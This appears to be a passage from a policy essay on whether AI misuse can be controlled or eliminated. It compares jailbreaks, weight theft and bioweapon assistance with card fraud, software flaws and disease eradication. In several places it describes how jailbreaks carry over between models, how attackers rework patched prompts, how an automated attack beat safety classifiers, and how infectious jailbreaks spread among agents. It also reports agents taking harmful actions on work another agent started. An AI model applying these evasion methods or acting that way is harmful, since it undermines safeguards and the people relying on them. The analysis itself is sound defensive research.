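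A single provider rarely sees a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts and may use different models at different stages. The Russian campaign that OpenAI reported in October had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI's records would have contained little of that work.

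Public incident databases depend on what others disclose. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is its entry for Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. Anyone counting entries would therefore count those accounts as one incident, the same as an entry about a single victim.

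When somebody runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider keeps a log. The victims usually can't tell whether AI was used either. Cisco Talos' *Spy vs. spy* explains that finished malware seldom reveals whether AI helped to write it, and expects more hidden use as models become small enough for ordinary hardware. Investigators might find prompts on a seized or badly secured machine, but they would first need a reason to look there. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences also connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could find out about the private model only because the researcher was also using Claude.

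Stronger safeguards may therefore move some misuse to places where nobody monitors it. Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one attempt to distil a model. This fits Anthropic's view that the models' safeguards work, but it is weak evidence, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months and because attackers who gave up on it could switch to a weaker or less protected model.

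### When the first visible case may be the disaster

People notice harms that happen often. Fraud victims complain, and fake images spread where others can see them, so a company or regulator can observe the damage, tighten a rule and check whether the damage falls. X's response to the Grok images was slow and incomplete, but it was possible because the harm was visible.

A catastrophic attack gives no such feedback. Suppose AI created a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that killed a million people. That would average 10,000 deaths a year, yet the chance of twenty years with no attack, and so no recorded deaths, would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Nobody could use such a record to find a tolerable level of misuse by trial and error.

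Companies therefore have to look for early steps, such as a suspicious research plan, which are easy to miss. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors evaluate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached the people who review suspicious activity.

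Anthropic later had a model search the raw transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own staff or from authorised red-teaming. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did no harm, but it went undetected for almost a year at a company that treats biological weapons as one of its most serious risks. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar failures it did not know about.

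### How much AI helps with biological weapons

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five biological research projects that the company considered worrying. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its services to develop biological weapons. All five projects involved working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude. Anthropic does not allege that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

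Anthropic's classifiers did well on the subjects they were designed for. They blocked a grant application for work, planned at a military research institute, that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They also blocked access to Claude's stronger models for a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, who exchanged thousands of messages with the weakest models. Anthropic thinks those models gave mainly clerical help.

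The blocks did not end either project's access to AI. The chikungunya application had come through a reseller serving dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the reseller's accounts in May 2026, but the reseller returned within days and then began using another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

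In the other three projects, the classifiers blocked little or nothing. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and it concedes that no classifier can reliably determine an expert's intentions.

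Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search is closer to the smallpox campaign's active case-finding than a list of notable incidents is. But it covered only Claude users whom the company could connect to those institutions.

Laboratory tests of the models are more worrying than these cases. According to ConductAtlas' *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on that model, Opus 4.8 designed DNA fragments that could evade gene-synthesis companies' screening for seven of ten pathogens. Making a weapon would take much more. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but cannot yet replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic previously set its threshold for stricter measures at significant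 help, which its models might have met, but has since raised it to replacing experts.

Sceptics doubt that this help would be much use to an untrained person. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) draws on a June 2026 assessment by Denmark's biosecurity centre. The centre thinks AI gives people without professional training a limited advantage because chatbots make errors that only an expert would notice. It cites a 2024 RAND experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, and those with a language model produced plans no more workable than those without one. A 2023 MIT exercise seemed to point the other way. Within an hour, a chatbot had suggested four possible pandemic pathogens to students and explained how to obtain them.

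The sceptics' stronger argument is historical. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, all of which failed. Islamic State spent more than $10 million a year on chemical and biological weapons and carried out dozens of chemical attacks, but there is no record that it ever had a usable biological weapon. Sørensen concludes that such groups lacked practical skill and organisation, which a chatbot that answers questions cannot supply.

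Both experiments used models that are now at least two years old, and Anthropic says it can no longer rule out meaningful help from current ones. A knowledgeable adviser might also have caught some of Aum's mistakes, so its failures don't prove that better advice would have been useless. It is still plausible that novices would fail, but testing this requires new experiments in which untrained people attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with today's models.

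The sceptics are more worried about trained scientists, and here they largely agree with Anthropic. The Danish centre expects AI to give competent people a significant advantage, especially in designing new agents, and estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. Almost all of them do legitimate research. A scientist who intended harm could ask the same questions about proteins and purification as their colleagues, and would not need to mention a weapon or use a jailbreak.

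## Card fraud and software flaws: harms held at a tolerated level

Banks don't expect to end card fraud, and software companies don't expect to ship programs without security flaws. In both cases, attackers change their methods when a defence improves. Even so, both industries have kept the damage low enough that people go on using cards and computers.

### What card fraud costs

Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) puts worldwide losses in 2024 at 6.43 cents per $100 spent, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The trade publication expects losses to reach $41 billion by 2030 but spending to grow faster, which implies a rate of about 5.8 cents. Its figures also imply that the United States loses about 10 cents per $100, twice the rate elsewhere. The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* puts fraud on cards issued in the European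 Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) at about 3 cents per €100 in the first half of 2023.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, covers a whole decade.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud per £100 spent | 8.4p | 8.4p | 6.0p | 5.7p |
| Losses from counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £12.8m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
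| Losses from online, phone and mail-order purchases | £432m | £470m | £396m | £424m |
| Cases of card fraud | 1.8m | 2.7m | 2.7m | 3.8m |

The loss rate fell by about a third while the number of cases doubled, because the average loss per case dropped from about £340 to £158. Banks have become better at limiting what a thief can take from each card, but more customers have to deal with a theft.

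Much of the defence against card fraud consists of scoring each payment by how likely it is to be fraudulent. The bank's software bases the score on how the amount, shop, place and device compare with the customer's usual behaviour. The bank approves payments with low scores, refuses those with high scores and may ask for more proof when the score is in between. British banks say they stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025.

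Chips made payment cards hard to counterfeit. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies it has a working duplicate. A chip computes a new code for each payment, using a secret key that never leaves the card. Counterfeit fraud on British cards has been falling since 2008, and most of what remains happens in countries that have not adopted chips.

Since 2020, European law has required "strong customer authentication" for online payments. The customer must provide two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports that in Cyprus in the first half of 2025, fraud losses were 1.1 cents per €100 on payments with this check and 3.7 cents on payments without it. The comparison probably overstates the check's benefit, because many of the unchecked payments go to merchants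 outside the EEA, where fraud may be more common anyway.

### Where the fraud went

A chip can't protect a payment made by typing a card number into a website. US debit-card fraud without the physical card rose by 6.74 cents per $100 between 2009 and 2021, according to Federal Reserve data cited in CMSPI's *State of the Industry Report* (2025). Fraud also moves to places with weaker checks. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA. AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* reports that online purchases from overseas merchants account for 3 percent of Australian card spending but 52 percent of card fraud.

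When banks began sending one-time codes, criminals started tricking customers into revealing them. Others skip the card and persuade the victim to make a bank transfer, for instance into an investment that does not exist. British losses to these authorised payments rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell from £784 million to £703 million. Nobody can tell how many of the scammers used to steal cards, and some of the scams counted in 2025 began years earlier. But a bank that looked only at unauthorised fraud would have concluded that losses were falling, when the combined total had risen.

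### Why the cheapest level of fraud is above zero

Suppose a bank handles a million payments of £100 each, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It loses £100 on every fraud it approves and £5 on every honest payment it refuses, through lost fees and customers who switch cards. The bank ranks the payments by fraud score and considers refusing them in batches, starting with the most suspicious.

| Batch | Frauds | Honest payments | Fraud prevented | Cost of refusing honest payments | Net gain |
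|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 500 | 500 | £50,000 | £2,500 | £47,500 |
| Next 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | £20,000 | £9,000 | £11,000 |
| Next 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 | £10,000 | £24,500 | −£14,500 |
| Last 992,000 | 200 | 991,800 | £20,000 | £4,959,000 | −£4,939,000 |

The bank does best by refusing the first two batches and accepting the remaining 300 frauds, which cost it 3p per £100. Stopping another 100 frauds would cost more than twice what it saved, and the only way to reach zero is to refuse every payment. In general, if q is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss from approving a fraud and C the cost of refusing an honest payment, the bank should refuse when

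q × L > (1 − q) × C.

With these figures, the bank should refuse any payment that is more than 4.8 percent likely to be fraudulent. Better scoring can reduce both fraud and refusals by concentrating more of the fraud in the first batches. Real systems still make many mistakes. Half of merchants report that honest payments are refused, according to data from the payments company Adyen in American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats*.

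The answer also depends on who bears the loss. British banks refund almost all card fraud, so they save money by preventing it. Customers in the EEA bore about 85 percent of losses from bank transfer fraud in 2024. If the bank in the example bore only 15 percent of each loss, L would be £15. Refusing the second batch would then save the bank £3,000 and cost it £9,000, so it would refuse only the first batch, and 500 frauds would remain instead of 300.

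The UK has tried to correct this for transfers. Since October 2024 payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, and they had repaid £243 million by the end of 2025, according to the PSR's *Fraud victims get £243 million back*. The regulator saw a drop in the kinds of fraud that the rule covers, but UK Finance's broader total rose by 19 percent in 2025, so it is too early to say how well the rule works. UK Finance complains that 66 percent of these scams begin online, while technology companies have no duty to reimburse anyone. Banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but a platform that bears none of the loss does have an L of zero in the formula above, and so has no financial reason to refuse anything.

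### Finding and fixing software flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the developer, who gets time to prepare a fix, or patch, before the details become public. The flaw receives a number in a shared catalogue called CVE and a severity score from 0 to 10. Anthropic modelled its jailbreak severity scale on these scores. A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use the published details to find the flaw.

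Attackers exploited only 422 of the more than 40,000 software flaws published in 2025, or about 1 percent, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. A severity score measures how bad an attack could be, not whether anyone will attempt it, and Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing what to fix by severity alone did no better than choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and it can give the same protection for about an eighth of the work. Security teams also consult lists of flaws that attackers have already exploited. A 2026 US government directive calls for patching within as little as three days when a flaw is on such a list or is otherwise especially dangerous.

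This system came under strain in 2026. In February, forecasters expected about 60,000 new flaws that year, with a 10 percent chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count alongside another, which gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The tracking site Zero Day Clock attributes some of the longer-term growth to more organisations being allowed to issue catalogue numbers.

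According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent of flaws. At that share, an increase from 48,150 flaws to 100,222 would double the number exploited, from about 670 to about 1,400. The evidence so far points to a smaller rise. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports from VulnCheck's data that published flaws increased by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while newly exploited ones increased by 10 percent. Google's much narrower count rose from an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Both counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication.

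There are too few people to fix the flaws. AI can find more than analysts can "verify, coordinate, and patch", according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). By the time of Garrity's study, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become catalogue entries. By 9 November, the number of entries had risen to 442.

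Suppose a team can fix 100 software flaws a month. It keeps up if it receives 90, but if that number doubles to 180, its backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 960 after a year. At an exploitation rate of 1.4 percent, though, attackers will exploit only two or three of each month's 180 flaws. A team that chooses what to fix at random leaves 44 percent of the exploited flaws unfixed, while a team with a good ranking can fix nearly all of them. Defenders can therefore stay in control when new flaws surge if they can tell early which ones attackers will exploit.

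Defenders have less time to respond to flaws before attackers exploit them. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In 23 percent of cases, the attack came on or before the day of publication, when most users had no patch to install. A list of exploited flaws protects later targets but not the first victims, because a flaw is listed only after it has been exploited.

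### Are jailbreaks like software flaws?

Resilient Cyber expects jailbreaks to follow the same path from alarming surprise to routine maintenance. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, accept the comparison but are more pessimistic. They argue that defenders lose an arms race when new attacks are much easier to develop than new defences, and that patching each jailbreak leaves many similar ones working. One very simple phrase worked against OpenAI's models for 22 months. The best-protected companies have since made attacks much harder, so the arms-race argument now applies mainly to models with weaker safeguards.

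Their other point has held up better. Programmers can avoid whole classes of flaw instead of patching them one by one, for instance by using a programming language that rules out certain memory errors. Where failure would be catastrophic, they can also pay to bring the number of flaws close to zero. Ordinary professional software has roughly 15 to 50 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code. NASA spends about $30 million a year to get this down to 0.01 in one program of 400,000 lines, which leaves about four mistakes instead of the 6,000 to 20,000 expected with ordinary methods. No developer can yet achieve comparable assurance for a large language model.

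### Which AI harms can be managed this way

Card fraud is manageable because banks can measure it, limit it, insure against it and mostly reverse it. Customers notice missing money and report it. A spending limit caps the loss on any one card. The losses are numerous and largely independent, so the yearly total is predictable. In the UK it stayed between £525 million and £671 million from 2016 to 2025, which banks can cover from their income. A refund restores the money, though not the victim's peace of mind.

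Software flaws fit the idea of a tolerated level of harm less well than card fraud does. Companies can often restore their systems from backups but cannot get stolen data back. A single flaw in widely used software can also expose thousands of companies at once, which is a problem for insurers, who rely on their customers not all claiming together.

AI misuse ranges from harms that resemble card fraud to harms with none of its convenient features.

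| Harm | Measurable? | Limited? | Insurable? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud with AI help | Mostly, from bank records | Yes, by payment limits | Yes | Mostly, by refunds |
| Hacking of ordinary companies | Partly | Usually | Partly | Systems yes, stolen data no |
| Sexualised images of real people | Only if public | No | Money cannot undo the harm | No |
| A weapon that kills very many people | Not before it happens | No | No | No |

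Even for ordinary fraud, AI companies lack one of the incentives that banks have to prevent it. When a scammer uses a chatbot, the victim or the victim's bank usually bears the loss, while the chatbot's developer mainly risks its reputation and the attention of regulators. The developer does lose out when its safeguards annoy honest customers, so the level of misuse that minimizes its own losses is likely to be higher than the level that minimizes society's.

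The bank's formula gives a very different answer for catastrophic misuse. If each missed fraud in the example cost £1 million instead of £100, even the last and safest batch would carry an expected loss of about £200 per payment, against £5 for refusing an honest one. The bank would have to refuse everybody until it could better tell who was paying. Anthropic made a similar choice when it gave Mythos only to selected partners.

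## Jailbreaks, weight leaks and misuse measured against the conditions for eradication

Banks can tolerate card fraud because each loss is small and they can usually refund it. A mass-casualty attack would be too large and irreversible to tolerate in the same way, so it matters whether any kind of AI misuse could realistically fall to zero. The table compares three AI problems with three diseases on the conditions that determined whether earlier eradication campaigns succeeded.

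| | Reservoir | Visibility of cases | Effective and lasting tool | Resistance | Zero shown somewhere | Incentive to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | None | High | Yes, the vaccine | None | Yes, in western and central Africa from 1970, later worldwide | Strong: vaccination could stop |
| Malaria | Mosquitoes remain and can restart spread | Partial: some carriers feel well | Effective, but wears out | To insecticides and drugs | Yes, in 47 countries | Fades as cases fall |
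| Polio | No animals, but the live vaccine can seed outbreaks | Low: 1 infection in 200 paralyses | Yes, with that drawback | None to the vaccine | Yes, India since 2011 | Disputed: the last cases are very expensive |
| Jailbreaks of hosted models | Other models to practise on | Partial | Works on known techniques, does not last | Deliberate and fast | Only in limited tests | Mixed: strict filters annoy customers |
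| Weight leaks | Every existing copy | Low unless the thief publishes | Security can prevent thefts; nothing recalls copies | Thieves change methods | Nobody can confirm it | Strong for closed models, none for published ones |
| Misuse | People with harmful aims, plus unprotected models | From high to almost none | None that covers all misuse | Deliberate and fast | No | Weak: others bear most of the losses |

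The last column affects how much effort makes sense. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) models this choice for infectious diseases. It finds that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, never a permanently high rate. A permanently high rate costs a great deal every year without ending the need for vaccination. If an AI problem cannot be eradicated, companies and governments may have to pay for strong protection indefinitely.

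### Jailbreaks: zero on one service, for one kind of harm

Someone who wants to jailbreak a hosted model can practise on a different one. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that worked first on small open-weight models and then on frontier systems. The company under attack cannot fix or withdraw those smaller models, so they remain a reservoir of jailbreaks.

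An AI company also sees only some of the jailbreaks of its models. Its logs record the requests that its classifiers block, but successful jailbreaks are the ones the classifiers miss. Outside researchers find some of these, but AI Frontiers reports that they lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies. Until recently, companies had not proposed a common definition of a serious case. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a shared severity rating in November 2026. If companies adopt it, outsiders could begin to compare their numbers.

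Repairs work well against known techniques, as Anthropic's 99 percent blocking rate for the Amazon technique shows, but less well against variations. Timm and colleagues expected that developers had already patched the exact wording of widely shared prompts, so they rebuilt the underlying ideas in new forms. Hundreds of the resulting combinations worked on two of the four models they tested.

Even so, one company might eliminate universal jailbreaks in one category of harm, most plausibly biological weapons. UK AISI suggests that categories with few innocent uses are easier to defend, and the company can screen every exchange on its own servers. In one small example, ten biological jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5.

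That result covers one fixed list of attacks. To certify elimination, a company would need something like the two-year search that followed the last smallpox case. It could count hours of expert attack instead. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every T hours on average, the chance of finding none in H hours is

e^(−H/T).

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak. If the rate of discovery is constant and the average search took about 580 hours, there would be only a 5 percent chance of finding none in 1,736 hours, so the average search probably takes longer. That is a lot of time for an attacker to spend, but it is far from proof that no jailbreak exists.

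The rate at which people discover jailbreaks can also jump. People had attacked Anthropic's classifiers for more than 3,700 hours with only one full success before UK AISI built the first automated attack to defeat them. Any certificate based on those 3,700 hours would no longer have been valid once that attack existed.

False positives are another obstacle, but companies can reduce them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. If the filters still stop weapons requests as reliably as before, the company can keep them strict for longer.

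A company could therefore conceivably eliminate universal jailbreaks in a narrow field on its own service, as long as it keeps testing and repairing its safeguards. No company has yet demonstrated this. Eradication would mean that safeguards could be switched off. It would require every developer to achieve elimination and people everywhere to stop discovering new techniques, and there is no sign of either.

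### Weight leaks: the next theft and the existing copies

No company can recall weights that strangers have already copied. The clean-up of Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from November 2008, suggests how hard a recall would be even if the owners cooperated. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tracked that clean-up for almost six years by logging infected machines as they tried to contact their controllers.

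Conditions for eradicating the worm were unusually favourable. Microsoft had already issued a patch, removal tools ran automatically, and the criminals had lost control of the network and abandoned it. But nearly a million machines still carried the worm at the end of the study. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these did not visibly speed up the clean-up. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

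Most of those owners did not know they had the worm and had no reason to keep it. People who download leaked weights want them and can store them offline, so a recall would probably do worse. Old weights become less important over time, and LLaMA now adds nothing to what newer free models offer. But a copy never loses its abilities, so a leaked model that could help someone build a biological weapon would stay dangerous after other models had caught up.

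Preventing the next theft is more realistic. The developer of a closed model controls the buildings and networks where the weights are kept, and a theft would hand its main product to a rival. It may also need to hold out for only a limited time. Suppose that five companies have comparable models and that each has a 5 percent chance per year of losing one to a thief. The chance that none of them does in t years is

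0.95^(5t).

This gives 88 percent for six months but only 46 percent for three years. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so six months of good security might cover most of the period in which stolen weights would give a hacker abilities that open-weight models lack. Security would have to last much longer for a dangerous ability that open-weight developers deliberately leave out of their models.

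One company could reasonably aim for zero thefts of one model during the months that matter most. A leading state might still steal it, and the company would struggle to prove that no theft had occurred, because a quiet one may leave no trace. This goal doesn't apply to developers who publish their weights, since they want people to have copies.

### Misuse: is intent the reservoir?

Harmful intent could sustain misuse as the forest monkeys sustained yellow fever, by being a source that no campaign can reach. Banning an account does not change the aims of a fraudster or a weapons programme, and the reseller that Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days.

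Harmful intent leads to AI misuse only when someone has access to a capable model, and safeguards can restrict that access. Neonatal tetanus, which health workers can eliminate while the bacterium stays in the soil, is therefore a closer comparison than yellow fever. Tetanus also does not pass from person to person. Dowdle notes that the definitions of control and elimination apply to non-infectious diseases too, so both are still meaningful goals for misuse even if harmful intent never spreads.

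The amount of intent is not fixed either. Many of the people who used Grok to undress people in photographs probably hadn't planned to until they saw other users' results and learned that a short request was enough. Restricting the feature may have removed much of that demand. Spies, professional thieves and arms buyers, however, had their aims before chatbots existed and would keep them if one chatbot refused to help. Intent is therefore a true reservoir for organised misuse but a much smaller one for casual misuse.

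The visibility of misuse varies just as widely, from the public Grok images to open-weight models run on home computers. No single tool covers both a request for a nerve agent and an ordinary-looking purchase of aircraft equipment, and attackers who are refused can change their story or switch models. AI companies also have less reason than banks to keep reducing losses.

Misuse as a whole can only be controlled. UK AISI similarly expects safeguards to reduce the scale and severity of malicious use "even if it cannot be eliminated entirely". For weapons that could kill very many people, a sensible target is the equivalent of what Dowdle calls elimination of disease, meaning that some harmful help may get through but no attack follows. The world may already meet that target, but nobody could certify it, because even with a 1 percent annual risk of an attack, the most likely outcome over twenty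 years is that none occurs.

### Epidemic models of computer viruses and AI agents

Researchers have used epidemic models to study computer viruses for decades. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, analysed 814 viruses that circulated between 1996 and 2000. Antivirus software usually became available within days or weeks of the first report, yet strains that survived their first two months typically lasted another 6 to 14 months. Standard models could not easily explain why these strains persisted without either dying out quickly or becoming widespread.

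In these models, a computer that someone has cleaned can catch the virus again. Let λ be the rate at which a virus passes along a connection, divided by the rate at which people clean infected machines. Normally the virus dies out if λ is below some threshold. But in networks like the internet, a few machines have vastly more connections than the rest, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the threshold disappears if such a network is large enough. In their simulated network, where machines had six connections on average, the share of infected machines settles at about

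2 × e^(−1/(3λ)).

With λ at 0.1, about 7 percent of machines are infected. Halving λ cuts this nearly thirtyfold, to about 0.25 percent. Defenders in such a network can therefore keep infections very low, but they cannot eliminate the virus while λ is above zero.

Defenders can do better by choosing which machines to protect. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey, describes simulations in which immunising the best-connected machines eradicated a virus, while immunising machines at random did not. In one growing network, protecting 20 percent of these hubs was enough. Protecting hubs helps little against someone who wants to cause harm, because that person can go directly to an unprotected model, however few connections it has.

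The models fit AI agents better. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, and many exchange messages and files, so a jailbreak can pass from one to another without a person copying it. *Agent Smith* (2024) simulated agents that chatted in random pairs, one asking and one answering. Let c be the share of agents carrying the infection, β the chance that a carrier infects a healthy agent it questions, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. The share then changes each round by

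βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

A small outbreak grows if β is more than twice γ and dies out otherwise. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) gives the same condition for growth. It also examines defences that spread a "cure" between agents, and finds that the cure must spread faster than both the original infection and reinfection.

Infectious jailbreaks among agents therefore have a threshold, which is a reason to think they could be eliminated, but current systems look far from reaching it. *AgentWorm* (2026) estimates an R0 of 21 to 32 for a self-spreading attack, assuming that each agent has five contacts and that operators clean 5 percent of infected agents per round. Even among agents running the most resistant model tested, about 95 percent end up infected. Cleaning half of the infected agents each round would cut R0 at least tenfold but still leave it above the threshold of 1.

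In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43 percent of the agents infected early on infected nobody else, while the 20 percent that infected the most others caused 62 percent of the infections. Screening what the most widely read agents share could therefore prevent much of the spread.

It is less certain whether this could happen outside a simulation. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful work that another agent appeared to have started. The agents took harmful actions in 40 to 95 percent of these cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks. The researchers also showed that data could pass between two test environments meant to be separate, but did not demonstrate a full outbreak.

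Nobody appears to have fitted an epidemic model to jailbreaks shared between people. Such a model would also have to include bypasses that people discover independently, which continue even when there is little copying. For human attackers, the lack of a threshold of spread below which jailbreaks would die out still counts heavily against elimination.

### Thinking attackers, instant repairs and short-lived models

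Jailbreaks are harder to eliminate than malaria in one respect, because attackers can read about a new safeguard, test it and look for its weak point, while malaria parasites depend on chance mutations to become resistant to a drug. Williams-King and colleagues add that language models give attackers unusual freedom because the models don't strictly separate instructions from data. Memory-safety errors, a comparable weakness in conventional software, still account for about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities after decades of research.

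Unlike the mosquitoes targeted by a spraying campaign, people who misuse AI can be discouraged when an attack takes too much time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker who goes from one model to the next may eventually settle for something less harmful, or attract attention and get caught. Safeguards can reduce misuse this way even when a determined expert could defeat them. The effect is weakest for states and committed terrorists, who pose the greatest risk of catastrophic harm.

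The strongest argument for elimination is that a developer can repair a hosted model for every user at once. Smallpox teams had to find and vaccinate people one by one, and in January 2009 a third of Windows machines still lacked a patch against the Conficker worm that had been released months earlier. By contrast, Anthropic's new classifier covered every Fable 5 user from the day the model returned. But central control can spread a mistake just as widely, as when one setting turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for its contractors. A developer can also repair only the weaknesses it knows about, in models it still hosts.

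Developers also replace their models every few months, which mostly makes elimination harder. If a new model has 64 exploitable weaknesses and its developer halves the number each month, four remain after four months, but the next model may bring the number back towards 64. Old weaknesses can also carry over to the new model. Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the next.

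Repairs can also carry over from one model to the next. A developer can guard a new model with the same external classifier, but would have to retrain a probe, because a probe depends on one model's internal activations. The developer can also withdraw a badly protected model from its service if it has not published the weights. If most protection carries over, replacing models often could even help, because each new model is a chance to remove a whole class of weakness.

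AI may speed up defence too. Models already write training examples for classifiers and search old conversations for signs of misuse. UK AISI built its automated attack so that companies could fix the weakness before criminals found it. Criminals can also automate their searches, so the benefit depends on who finds a weakness first and how quickly the developer fixes it.

Even an excellent tool can take a long time to eliminate a problem. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, quote the vaccination pioneer Edward Jenner predicting the "annihilation" of smallpox in 1801, 176 years before its last natural case. Much of that delay came from getting a working vaccine to everyone who needed it. Distributing a fix is much less of a problem for hosted models, so faster defence improves the chances of eliminating jailbreaks on a company's own service. It helps much less with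 stolen weights or misuse on private computers, where the developer can neither see the problem nor deliver a fix.

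## What lasting control would require

Controlling AI misuse has no end date, so whoever funds it must be able to keep paying. A lasting programme would set a target for each kind of harm, look for misuse, fix the weaknesses that allow it and make it harder for banned users to return. AI companies would also have to share what they learn and meet common minimum standards. Some misuse would still get through, so the programme would also need defences outside the models, such as checks on DNA orders.

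### A target for each harm

British banks can report that card fraud costs 5.7p per £100 spent, but AI companies have no comparable figure for misuse. Many instead publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and finds such thresholds in nine. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry applies to a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

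These thresholds determine when a company adds safeguards, but not how much misuse may remain. Few of the policies cover fraud or sexualised images. A regulator could fill that gap by setting a separate target for each harm. It might limit the losses that banks trace to AI-assisted scams, and the number of hours a company takes to stop producing sexualised images. X needed about two weeks to restrict Grok.

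Banks, police and victims' groups would have to collect and share the data, which takes money and staff time. Who sets the target also matters, because a company that sets its own can pick one it already meets.

### Finding misuse before it succeeds

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, published *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current models. The paper assumes that jailbreaks will keep working and proposes a way to catch the people who use them. In its plan for a biology service, several AI monitors would score every question, and human experts would read the most suspicious 0.1 percent. The company would permanently ban anyone it found seeking a weapon and report them to the FBI.

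The monitors can miss most dangerous questions and still work, because the attacker has to ask so many. If making a weapon takes 100 questions and the company catches each one with a probability of 5 percent, the chance of catching the attacker is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰,

or 99.4 percent. For a service that receives a million questions a day, experts would have to read 1,000 of them. At five minutes each, that takes about ten people working full time.

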